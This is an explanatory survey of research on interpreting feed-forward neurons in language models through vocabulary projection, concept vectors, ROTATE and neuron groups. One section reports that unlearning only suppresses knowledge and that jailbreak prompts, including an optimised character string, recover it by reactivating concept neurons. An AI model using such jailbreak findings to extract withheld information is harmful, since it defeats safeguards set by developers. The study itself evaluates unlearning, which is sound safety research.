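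In the output test, labels based on effects instead did better than labels based on activating texts, and combinations of all three kinds of evidence did best. Even the best labels for feed-forward components reached only 45 to 50 percent, compared with about 66 percent for residual stream components. Projection labels did worst in the early layers and improved towards the final layers.

A correct label can still fail the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their components harder to steer. If amplifying a neuron hardly changes the text, or turns it into nonsense, the judge can't recognise even a perfect label. They also call the test fairly noisy. The 45 to 50 percent figure is better read as a lower limit on how often labels describe effects correctly than as an estimate.

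The two kinds of label often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the activation-based and projection-based labels of 100 components side by side, using only labels that had passed both tests. The components were features, the parts into which sparse autoencoders split a model's vectors, so the figures may not hold for neurons. In 41 cases the two labels were similar, and in 23 the projection gave a broader version of the same concept. In another 23 the labels described different aspects that made sense together, as in the business and war example. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation.

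Vocabulary labels can also help find inputs that a text search missed. Some features are called dead because no text in a large dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the projected tokens and from sentences that fitted the labels. The prompts activated 62 percent of a sample of dead residual-stream features but only 9.1 percent of the dead features sampled from feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker followed by a single token.

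Projection labels can also describe only what tokens can express, so a neuron that tracks a word's position in the sentence may get a meaningless label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini both ends of each token list and did not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones. In a gated model such as Llama 3.1, such a label therefore doesn't show which effect the neuron has on the concept.

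### Vectors for specific concepts

Most neurons have vague labels or none, but a small minority have token lists about one specific thing, such as Harry Potter or Netflix. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the value vectors of these neurons concept vectors. They collected 285 of them from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and from OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information. They reasoned that if a method has really removed what a model knows about Harry Potter, a value vector full of Harry Potter words should not remain intact.

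Each model has 352,256 value vectors. Hong and colleagues first discarded 30 percent of the vectors in each layer, based on each vector's average score across all tokens. They took this average as a sign of how strongly the vector promotes a concept. That is doubtful, because a high average alone does not change any token's probability, so the filter may have discarded some good candidates.

GPT-4 then scored the top 200 tokens of every remaining vector from 0 to 1 for how much they concentrated on a specialised topic. The preprint of the same study, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024), gives the cut-off as 0.85. The researchers read the lists that passed and kept those with a clear, concrete concept. They took vectors only from the middle and upper layers, because concepts in the early layers tended to be general, such as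 Italian culture, or syntactic, such as plural verbs. This left 130 candidates in Llama 2 and 245 in OLMo, or about one vector in 1,900.

| Concept | Model and layer | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Llama 2, layer 20 | Harry, Pot, Hog, Vol, Ministry, Herm, wand |
| Netflix | Llama 2, layer 19 | streaming, fli, Prime, HD, watch, buffer |
| UFO | OLMo, layer 22 | anomalous, reported, encounters, ET, disappear |
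| Olympic Games | OLMo, layer 25 | medal, Rio, Tokyo, athletes, bronze |

Many of these tokens are fragments, such as "Herm" for Hermione and "Vol" for Voldemort. A reader who knows the books can easily recognise them as a group, even though each is hard to recognise alone. The preprint also shows vectors for Harry Potter, McDonald's and the Olympics in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 1.5 72B, so such vectors are not limited to the two models in the benchmark.

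### Damaging a concept vector

In addition to using the token lists, Hong and colleagues tested how each concept vector affected the model's answers. GPT-4 wrote ten simple questions about each concept, such as who Harry Potter's best friends are, and the unmodified model answered them. They then added random noise to the concept vector, left all other weights unchanged, and asked the same questions again, along with questions about five other concepts. They compared the new answers with the old ones using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A vector stayed in the benchmark only if the score for its own concept was at least 0.2 lower than the score for the others.

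In Llama 2, 81 percent of the candidates passed, and in OLMo, 73 percent did. This is probably the study's best evidence that the labels mean something, because GPT-4 and the researchers chose them by reading word lists, and in about three-quarters of cases the label correctly predicted which questions the model would answer differently.

The final benchmark has 105 concepts in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo. For this benchmark, Hong and colleagues used a stronger form of damage. They added the noise, then trained only the damaged vector to make text about the concept less likely. In Llama 2, the BLEU score fell to 0.53 for questions about the concept and only to 0.95 for other questions. In OLMo, the scores were 0.33 and 0.79. Damaging a random concept vector instead barely changed the answers to questions about the concept.

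The gap between the two scores is partly due to selection, since every vector in the benchmark had already passed a test with the same kind of noise and the same questions. The gap also does not show that the vector stores the knowledge. Each value vector in Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of them adds a vector about 6.4 long. The published similarities between damaged and original vectors imply that the originals are about 1.3 long. So whenever a damaged neuron fires, it adds a random vector about five times as long as the original. If the neuron fires mainly on questions about Harry Potter, this alone would damage the answers to those questions and leave others intact, whatever the value vector had contributed before.

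The sample answers in the preprint fit this explanation. When asked which school Harry Potter attends, the damaged Llama 2 wrote "Harry Pot R P" and other fragments, and several other answers turned into long rows of the letter R. A model that had only lost some facts would more likely have given a fluent wrong answer. Setting the vector to zero would show how much of the effect comes from losing the original vector and how much from the noise.

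Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a concept vector may hold only part of the knowledge about its concept and may also encode parts of other concepts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more selective method, which removes only the directions associated with the concept.

### Unlearning that leaves the vectors intact

The benchmark's main use was to examine existing unlearning methods. Most of them retrain the whole model. Gradient ascent trains it to make texts about the concept less likely, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a text about something else. MEMIT instead edits the feed-forward weights of four layers directly, changing about 44,000 value vectors per concept. The table gives the results for Llama 2, then those for OLMo. Token overlap compares the vector's lists of top tokens before and after unlearning.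 It is the number of tokens the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across them.

| Method | Token overlap | BLEU, target concept | BLEU, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.12 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.06 |
| DPO | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.07 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Damaging the concept vector | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

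Gradient ascent and DPO changed the answers far more than damaging a single vector did, yet they left the concept vectors almost unchanged. Even a method that trained only the value vectors barely altered the token lists. The retrained models also gave very different answers to questions about other concepts, and in OLMo, DPO changed those answers more than the ones it was supposed to change. The BLEU scores somewhat overstate this damage, because a correct answer in new words also gets a low score.

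If the value vectors stay the same, the change must come from elsewhere, possibly from the coefficients. For ten concepts in Llama 2, Hong and colleagues measured how strongly the concept vector's neuron fired on questions about its concept. The average coefficient was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after a variant of gradient ascent, and 1.42 after DPO. Other neurons in the same layers averaged close to zero. The positive coefficients also confirm that these neurons promote the tokens at the top of their lists, which is not guaranteed in gated models like Llama 2.

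Hong and colleagues then tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce what it was trained to withhold. With the most effective one, an automatically optimised string of characters, the coefficient rose to 3.51 in the model retrained by gradient ascent and to 2.92 in the DPO model, both higher than in the original model without a jailbreak. They conclude that unlearning suppresses the knowledge without erasing it, and that jailbreaks undo the suppression.

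The intact vectors and the recovered answers support the first half of this claim. The second half is less certain, because the same jailbreak also raised the coefficient in the original model, from 2.50 to 4.02, where there was nothing to lift. Some of the hand-written jailbreaks also mention the concept an extra time or include a long Wikipedia passage about it, which could make its neuron fire more strongly even without jailbreaking. Translating the questions into German lowered the coefficient in all three models, so these neurons seem partly tied to English.

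Damaging the concept vector made jailbreaks less successful. On the same ten concepts in Llama 2, it kept the BLEU score for jailbroken questions about the target concept at 0.05 or below, while scores for other concepts were 0.7 to 0.8. Retrained models that preserved as much about other concepts scored over 0.4 higher on the target. However, these ten vectors were unusually specific to their concepts, and a low score can again mean garbled text. In OLMo, editing with MEMIT protected against jailbreaks better than damaging a single vector did, which suggests that information about a concept is spread over many value vectors in that model.

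## Separating several concepts mixed in one value vector

Value vectors about one specific thing, like the Harry Potter vector in Llama 2, are rare. Most have top-token lists that are hard to label, probably in part because the vectors mix several concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and influences the model's behaviour on both. The ROTATE method (Avrahamy and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's weight vectors into parts with cleaner token lists.

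### Why concepts share a neuron

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this on small networks, one of which had to store five features in two numbers. When the features often occurred together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored all five in overlapping directions. Overlap causes errors mainly when two features occur at once, so it does little harm if they rarely do. Most topics are absent from any given sentence, so a language model could save space in the same way. But a neuron that fires on two unrelated topics has only one value vector, so training has to fit that vector to both.

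Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Some neurons may also only appear polysemantic. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) cite Nick Cammarata's proposal that many seemingly unrelated patterns come from a neuron generalising repeatedly from one pattern to similar ones.

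Nobody has a reliable count of polysemantic neurons. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Some of the other neurons may have represented a single concept that GPT-4 failed to recognise.

Projection onto the vocabulary is linear, so when a value vector mixes several concepts, each token's score is the sum of the contributions from each concept. If one concept is much stronger than the others, its tokens fill the top of the token list and hide the rest. If many concepts are about equally strong, the list may show none of them clearly.

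Suppose a value vector is the sum of 25 components and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Each component gives 30 related tokens a score of 5 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to all the others. The noise from 25 components adds up to a standard deviation of about 5, so 30 tokens would score above 16 by chance. Only about one in a hundred of the related tokens would score that high. Most of the top 30 would be tokens that happened to get small positive scores from many components, and a person would struggle to name what they share.

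### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

To find the components, Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from all the others. For a list of token scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives outliers a very large weight, and subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero. If one token in a hundred has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is about 95.

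Adding independent lists of scores together gives a distribution closer to a bell curve. The sum of 25 independent lists like the one above would have a kurtosis of only 3.8, a twenty-fifth of the original. Searching for directions with high kurtosis may therefore undo the mixing. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals, uses the same idea, but it compares many observations, whereas ROTATE compares the scores of one weight vector across the vocabulary.

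Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether kurtosis is linked to concepts, using the concept vectors that Hong and colleagues had selected by reading their tokens. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 and 95 percent in OLMo. High kurtosis also appears to result from training. In OLMo 2 7B, kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the middle and final layers.

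High kurtosis doesn't always indicate a concept. Some tokens rarely occurred in training and have extremely long vectors, so they stand out in almost any projection. ROTATE excludes known tokens of this kind from the start, because the search would otherwise keep returning to them.

### How ROTATE searches

Given a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It uses gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to minimise the loss

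L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where U is the unembedding matrix and cos is the cosine similarity. The first term rewards kurtosis, and the rest penalises moving away from w. The number λ sets the balance between them. In trials on separate neurons, a λ of 0.1 gave components that together reconstructed the original vector well but overlapped heavily. With 0.5, they were more distinct but reconstructed less of it, and the best compromise lay in between.

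Instead of adjusting v directly, ROTATE learns a vector h and reflects w in the plane perpendicular to it. This is a Householder reflection:

v = w − 2 (w · h)/(h · h) h

For example, if w is (3, 4) and h is (1, −1), then w · h is −1, h · h is 2, and v is (4, 3). The reflection changes the direction but keeps the length at 5. A single reflection can reach every candidate, because a suitable h can turn w into any other vector of the same length. That explains why Avrahamy and colleagues got nearly the same results with two reflections, which together make a rotation.

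One search gives one component, which they call a vocabulary channel. The full procedure repeats the search:

1. Start from a random h and minimise the loss for up to 3,000 steps.
2. Save the resulting channel.
3. Find the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the channel's mean, and set their scores to zero in all later kurtosis calculations.
4. Return to the original w and search again, for 50 rounds in total.

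Without the masking in step 3, the search mostly finds the same channel again. After 20 rounds on neurons from Gemma 2 2B, the channels accounted for 78 percent of the original vector's length with masking and 19 percent without it. Subtracting each channel from w before the next round, a more common approach, also worked less well than masking.

The search needs only the model's weights, not text. Splitting one of the three weight vectors of every neuron in a layer takes 3.8 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B and 6.7 hours for Llama 3.1 8B.

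In Gemma 2 2B, the value vector of neuron 6528 in layer 18 has one channel with "mother", "father" and "parent", another with "ride", "bike" and "motorcycle", and a third with "mechanical" and "mechanism". A positive coefficient promotes the first group and suppresses the other two. By contrast, neuron 496 in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B has channels for "follow", "orders" and "obedience", which look like aspects of one concept.

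ROTATE could add a concept to a vector that didn't contain it. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions in it have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A vector can therefore have a similarity of 0.98 with w and 0.2 with an arbitrary token, which would put that token almost ten standard deviations above the average. Staying close to w doesn't prove that the tokens were important in w. When Avrahamy and colleagues repeated the search from four random starting points on 50 neurons, they mostly found the same channels, so the results don't depend much on the starting point. But comparing the channels with what the neurons do gives better evidence.

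### Do the channels match what activates the neuron?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the input side, they split each neuron's gate key, the vector that controls whether a gated neuron is active.

They compared the channels with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an internal vector x into a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. The decoder has one learned direction, or feature, for each number, and adds up the features in those proportions to rebuild x. In the standard version, researchers train both parts to minimise

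‖x − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt vector and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second favours using few features. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept. Training requires internal vectors from a large amount of text. For each neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 15 features from existing autoencoders that aligned best with its gate key.

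A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and text examples. To test faithfulness, the researchers used an input test similar to that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but with 40 sentences of each kind, and a channel passed only if the difference in activation was statistically significant. To test completeness, a judge model read a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to tell the description of the best-matching channel apart from four descriptions from other neurons. The table shows the success rates, with the better of two description methods used for the autoencoder features.

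| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness: autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness: chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness: ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness: autoencoder features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness: chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

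ROTATE scores well above chance in every layer, which is good evidence that many channels describe the neuron they came from. But more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The descriptions also drew on text examples as well as token lists, so the scores don't measure the token lists alone.

Beating the autoencoder features is less impressive, because those autoencoders learned to break up the residual stream, not the weights of individual neurons. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) also reports that autoencoders with partly random features scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability.

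Avrahamy and colleagues also removed one channel from a neuron's gate key. Activations fell towards zero on texts that matched this channel and stayed almost the same on texts that matched other channels. The first result partly follows from the method, because they matched each text to the channel with the largest dot product, so removing that channel removes much of the neuron's input. The second result is more informative, because if the channels overlapped heavily, removing one would have reduced activations on the other texts too.

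They also combined ROTATE's channel descriptions into one description per neuron. On texts that activated a neuron moderately, a judge model preferred the combined descriptions to those from an elaborate text-based method in 63 to 69 percent of cases. But the judge was told to accept a description if any one of its themes fitted, without penalising the others, which favours long lists of themes. One neuron in Llama fired on the word "poem" in a passage about prose poetry. The judge chose the text-based description, which mentioned poetic forms, over the ROTATE description, which listed code snippets, numerical identifiers, Slavic language fragments and coupons.

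### Removing a channel from a value vector

All the channels in a value vector act together whenever the neuron fires, so Avrahamy and colleagues couldn't match each channel to its own texts the way they had for gate keys. They instead used Patchscopes, a method that makes a model generate a text description of one of its internal vectors.

The prompt consists of a few repetitions, "cat→cat; 135→135; hello→hello;", followed by a placeholder. The researchers replaced the placeholder's vector with the neuron's value vector before the first layer, which tends to make the model continue with words related to that vector. They counted how many generated tokens were among a channel's top 50, then removed that channel from the value vector and counted again.

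Removing a channel reduced the share of its tokens by 87 to 90 percent on average. For the channel with "wasn't" and "didn't" in neuron 9005 of Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from about 18 percent to 2 percent. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised the share by 14 to 24 percent on average. But the standard deviation was 55 to 60 percentage points, so the effect varied widely, and the average doesn't show that other channels stayed intact in any particular neuron.

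The test also doesn't measure how the neuron affects ordinary text. In normal use, a neuron in layer 18 adds its value vector to a residual stream that already contains a prediction, and only the later layers process the result. In the test, the vector replaces a word at the bottom of the model and passes through every layer. The researchers also multiplied it by 400, because value vectors are far shorter than token embeddings. The result shows that the model can decode the channel's concept from the vector and that removing the channel makes this much harder, but not whether the model would use fewer of these words when writing normally.

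### What the raw token list leaves out

A simpler way to find several concepts is to keep reading down the raw token list. Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on 20 neurons in Gemma 2 2B. They treated the top 50 tokens in the projection of the gate key as one channel, masked them, did the same with the next 50, and so on. Both results were below chance, with 10 percent of these lists passing the faithfulness test and completeness at 4 percent, against 20 percent for guessing.

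The raw lists went through the same procedure of showing tokens to a language model and testing its descriptions, but did no better than chance, so the procedure alone doesn't explain ROTATE's scores. FastICA, a standard version of independent component analysis, also did no better than chance when applied to the token embeddings most and least similar to the gate key.

The control is a limited test of ordinary token lists. It covered few neurons in one model, and it used gate keys rather than value vectors. A researcher would normally read only the first batch of 50, but the score also includes later batches. The completeness of 4 percent is also strange, since a judge given useless descriptions should still guess correctly a fifth of the time. In the easier input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, labels from the raw projections of value vectors did clearly better than chance. A plain list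 can therefore give some information about what activates a neuron, but reading more of it is a poor way to find the neuron's other concepts.

On the same 20 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues checked how each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the raw list. About 97 percent were outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000. They conclude that ROTATE reveals tokens that the raw projection does not. However, tokens picked at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the raw vector gives the typical channel token a roughly average score. This is either because other channels cancel its contribution or because the search itself introduced the token.

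If the channels of a value vector cancel on a token, the neuron does not directly promote that token, however clear the individual channels look. The raw projection still shows the neuron's direct effect, subject to layer normalisation and the sign of the coefficient. But the neuron may contain concepts that the projection's top tokens don't reveal, even when those tokens share one dominant concept or have no clear theme.

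Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE, like other vocabulary methods, misses neurons whose role can't be expressed in tokens, such as those that regulate the model's confidence. They had chosen layers to suit vocabulary projection. When they tested other layers, every score stayed above chance, but most were lower than in layer 18 of Llama. They tested only two models, both small by current standards.

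### Looking for groups of neurons

If one neuron takes part in several concepts, one concept may also involve several neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for neurons that are active together. They run a model on text and record the coefficients of all the neurons in a layer in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token of text. Then they approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

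A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature that combines a small set of neurons with positive or negative weights. Y contains only zeros and positive numbers, which specify how strongly each feature is present at each token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because only one of the two matrices has to be non-negative. Researchers can multiply each neuron's value vector by its weight in a feature, add the results into a single vector, and project that vector onto the vocabulary as before.

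Unlike ROTATE, this requires activation data, and a concept missing from the text can't appear in the features. But Y shows which passages each feature came from. Shafran and colleagues tested the features by amplifying them while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B continued the words "I think that". A judge model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. In every layer tested, the features scored higher than those of sparse autoencoders, including small autoencoders trained on the same data with the same number of features. They often matched or beat directions that the researchers computed from example sentences about the concept. However, the largest factorisation had only 400 features, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well with the many thousands of features in a large autoencoder.

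In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues found features for the seven days of the week that shared a core group of neurons, while each day also had neurons of its own. They amplified each group and measured how the logits changed. The table shows the results for three of the days.

| Neurons amplified | "Tuesday" | "Thursday" | "Saturday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.7 | +5.8 | +5.4 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −2.4 | −3.2 |
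| Thursday only | −1.0 | +4.5 | −1.7 |
| Saturday only | −0.7 | −0.7 | +2.4 |

The core neurons promote all the days about equally, and the others select one day. The Tuesday neurons do so mainly by suppressing the other days, which you would miss if you read only their top tokens. The separation isn't perfect, since the Thursday neurons also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6.

Recent work supports using neurons as building blocks, despite their polysemanticity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. Shilov and colleagues used ten million texts to search for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a task in advance. They linked neurons that often influenced the same predictions, then tested the resulting groups by switching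 neurons off. Groups of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one feed-forward layer on 10.3 percent of new texts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline.

One of their groups has six neurons, each in a different layer, and after "an" it promotes words that begin with a vowel. Removing all six greatly changed the model's predictions on most texts that ended in "an". In a closer test on 100 texts, the researchers switched off almost all other feed-forward neurons in those six layers. The strongest of the six neurons could then restore most of the original prediction by itself, yet removing it while the other five were active had almost no effect. A value vector's label may therefore be correct even if deleting the vector leaves the output unchanged, because other neurons can make up for the loss.

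## What value vectors do to a prediction and what their projection misses

A token list shows which tokens' scores a value vector raises most, but a layer adds thousands of these vectors at once, and the model must still produce one prediction. Feed-forward layers could raise the score of the token the model eventually predicts, lower the scores of other tokens, or do both. In 2022, Geva and colleagues concluded that they mostly raise the predicted token's score. Researchers have since found many neurons that lower tokens' scores, and neurons whose effect doesn't appear in any token list.

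### Promotion and elimination

Geva and colleagues studied the moments at which the leading candidate changes. They took 2,000 examples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the logit lens to rank the vocabulary before and after each feed-forward layer. The models were WikiLM and GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They looked for two kinds of event:

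- Saturation: a layer moves the model's final answer into first place, where it stays until the last layer. For example, "dog" rises from third place to first, overtaking "cow" and "cat".
- Elimination: the leading candidate loses first place. For each example, they used the layer in which it fell furthest, such as "cow" dropping from first place to fifth.

They then computed the score that each of the layer's ten largest sub-updates gave to the token that rose or fell. The table shows the highest, mean and lowest of the ten scores, averaged over all events.

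| Token | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, rose to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, lost first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, rose to first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, lost first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

A few sub-updates strongly promoted the tokens that rose. Tokens that fell had average scores close to zero, so Geva and colleagues inferred that they fall because other tokens overtake them, not because the layer pushes them down directly. In GPT-2, the ten sub-updates together added about 13 to the score of a rising token and about 1 to that of a falling one.

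This is reasonable evidence that promotion happens, but it doesn't rule out elimination. In GPT-2, the lowest scores were further below zero for the tokens that rose than for those that fell, so some large sub-updates lowered the scores of tokens that rose overall. In WikiLM, the means were near zero for both groups, and the argument there depends only on the highest scores.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because a token with a score of 0.1 loses probability if its rivals get 3. To show that a layer neither promotes nor demotes the previous top token, Geva and colleagues would have had to compare that token's score with a reference point, such as the average score over the vocabulary.

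The ten largest sub-updates also make up only about 5 percent of a layer's total by size. In GPT-2, randomly chosen sub-updates gave rising tokens an average score of 0.01. If the layer's other 4,086 neurons match that average, together they add about 41 to a rising token's score, three times as much as the ten largest. They may add a similar amount to every other token, which would leave the prediction unchanged, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

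The test also excluded saturation events in the last layer, where GPT-2 Medium most often settled on its final answer. In a separate count of 10,000 examples, it did so only in the last layer 34 percent of the time.

In another analysis, Geva and colleagues tracked the leading candidate's scores through the whole network, including the last layers. The mean score was zero or above until the last few layers. In layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of WikiLM, some of the largest sub-updates gave the leading candidate strongly negative scores.

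To find the source of the extreme scores, Geva and colleagues sorted each model's value vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction. A few clusters, containing 1.7 percent of the vectors in GPT-2 and 1.1 percent in WikiLM, accounted for the extremes. Some of these vectors promote common tokens, such as stopwords, and occur in all layers. Others occur in the upper layers and promote tokens that are almost never correct, such as very rare words. Both kinds were active mainly when the text had at most three tokens or when the next token was obvious, like the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors for unlikely tokens pass along a settled prediction without changing its top tokens.

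An early-exit rule used the clusters of the ten largest sub-updates to predict when WikiLM's answer would no longer change, so that the model could skip its remaining layers. The rule gave the same answer as the full model in 94.1 percent of cases and skipped 20 percent of the layers on average.

### Neurons that suppress tokens

Two years later, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked at the whole vocabulary projection of each neuron instead of its top tokens. They used five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights, and described the shape of each list of scores with kurtosis and two other statistics. Skew shows whether the tokens that stand out are mostly at the top or the bottom, and variance measures how widely the scores spread overall. They found three types of neuron:

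- Prediction neurons raise a small group of related tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged, so they have high kurtosis and positive skew. One of them raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.
- Suppression neurons lower a small group of related tokens, so they have high kurtosis and negative skew. One of them lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other, so they have high variance. One of them raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

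The top 30 tokens reveal little about what a suppression neuron does, because the tokens that matter are at the bottom of its list. They can also mislead for a partition neuron that affects thousands of tokens, since the 30 with the highest scores may look arbitrary. The annotators in the 2022 study saw only the top 30, so they would probably have missed the role of many such neurons. Reading both ends of the list and computing the three statistics takes almost no extra work.

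From about halfway through the network, prediction neurons become more common with each layer. Near the end, the balance suddenly shifts towards suppression neurons. All five copies of GPT-2 showed this pattern, and the results were largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models have separate matrices for embedding and scoring tokens, so sharing one matrix doesn't cause the pattern.

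All of these models use GELU, so a neuron with negative skew suppresses its tokens when it fires strongly. In a gated model, researchers can't classify neurons by skew without also checking the sign of their coefficients.

Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year such as "1970". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that it corrects an overconfident prediction. If a model gives years a combined probability of 90 percent, lowering all their logits by 1 reduces this to 77 percent without changing which year is the most likely. The lower probability is more accurate if a year follows only about three-quarters of the time in such texts.

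They also found several prediction and suppression neurons for the same group of tokens. They interpret these as an ensemble, in which combining many neurons with partly independent errors gives a more reliable estimate. The activation patterns fit this explanation, but a direct test would be to remove some of these neurons and check whether the model's probabilities become less accurate.

Gurnee and colleagues revised the 2022 claim to say that late feed-forward layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts. This seems right and agrees with the negative scores that Geva and colleagues had seen in the last layers. Promotion is still a fair summary of the layers between the middle of the network and the last few, where prediction neurons become increasingly common.

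Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose a similar order in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, where the last two of a language model's four stages are "prediction ensembling" and "residual sharpening". When they deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy without retraining. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to do overlapping work, and the boundary between promotion and suppression is unlikely to be sharp.

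If a neuron suppresses a group of words, a label based only on its tokens would make it look like a neuron to remove to someone trying to reduce those words, but switching it off should make them more likely.

### Early layers and the output vocabulary

Projecting a value vector onto the vocabulary applies the unembedding matrix to it directly, as if no layers came between. This is accurate for the last layer, apart from the normalisation. But dozens of layers follow the first layer of a large model, and an early layer's output may not be in a form that the matrix can turn into sensible words.

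In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured how closely each layer's output points towards the final prediction. He trained nine 12-layer models with the same dimensions as the smallest GPT-2 and reported results for the five that trained successfully. He applied the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to each layer's output, then calculated the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0 degrees means the output supports exactly the final prediction, and 90 degrees means it neither supports nor opposes that prediction on balance.

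For feed-forward layers, the angle was about 85 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.09) through most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees (about 0.57) over the last four layers. For attention layers, it stayed between 75 and 96 degrees throughout. The final answer ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, and in 39 percent of cases this happened only at the last layer.

Oskin argues that the early layers keep away from the output directions because attention averages vectors from many positions in the text. If these vectors contained predictions of the next word, averaging would mix the predictions for different positions. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the output directions. This increased the model's prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated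 vector and attention did no averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05, so the harm came from the mixing. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in small models.

The angles don't show that early layers lack content in the form of words. If a layer raises the scores of medical terms in a sentence about a hospital and the next word is "the", its output will also be at a wide angle to the final logits. The measurement also covers whole layers, and Geva and colleagues had found that the sum of a layer's value vectors is much harder to read than the individual vectors.

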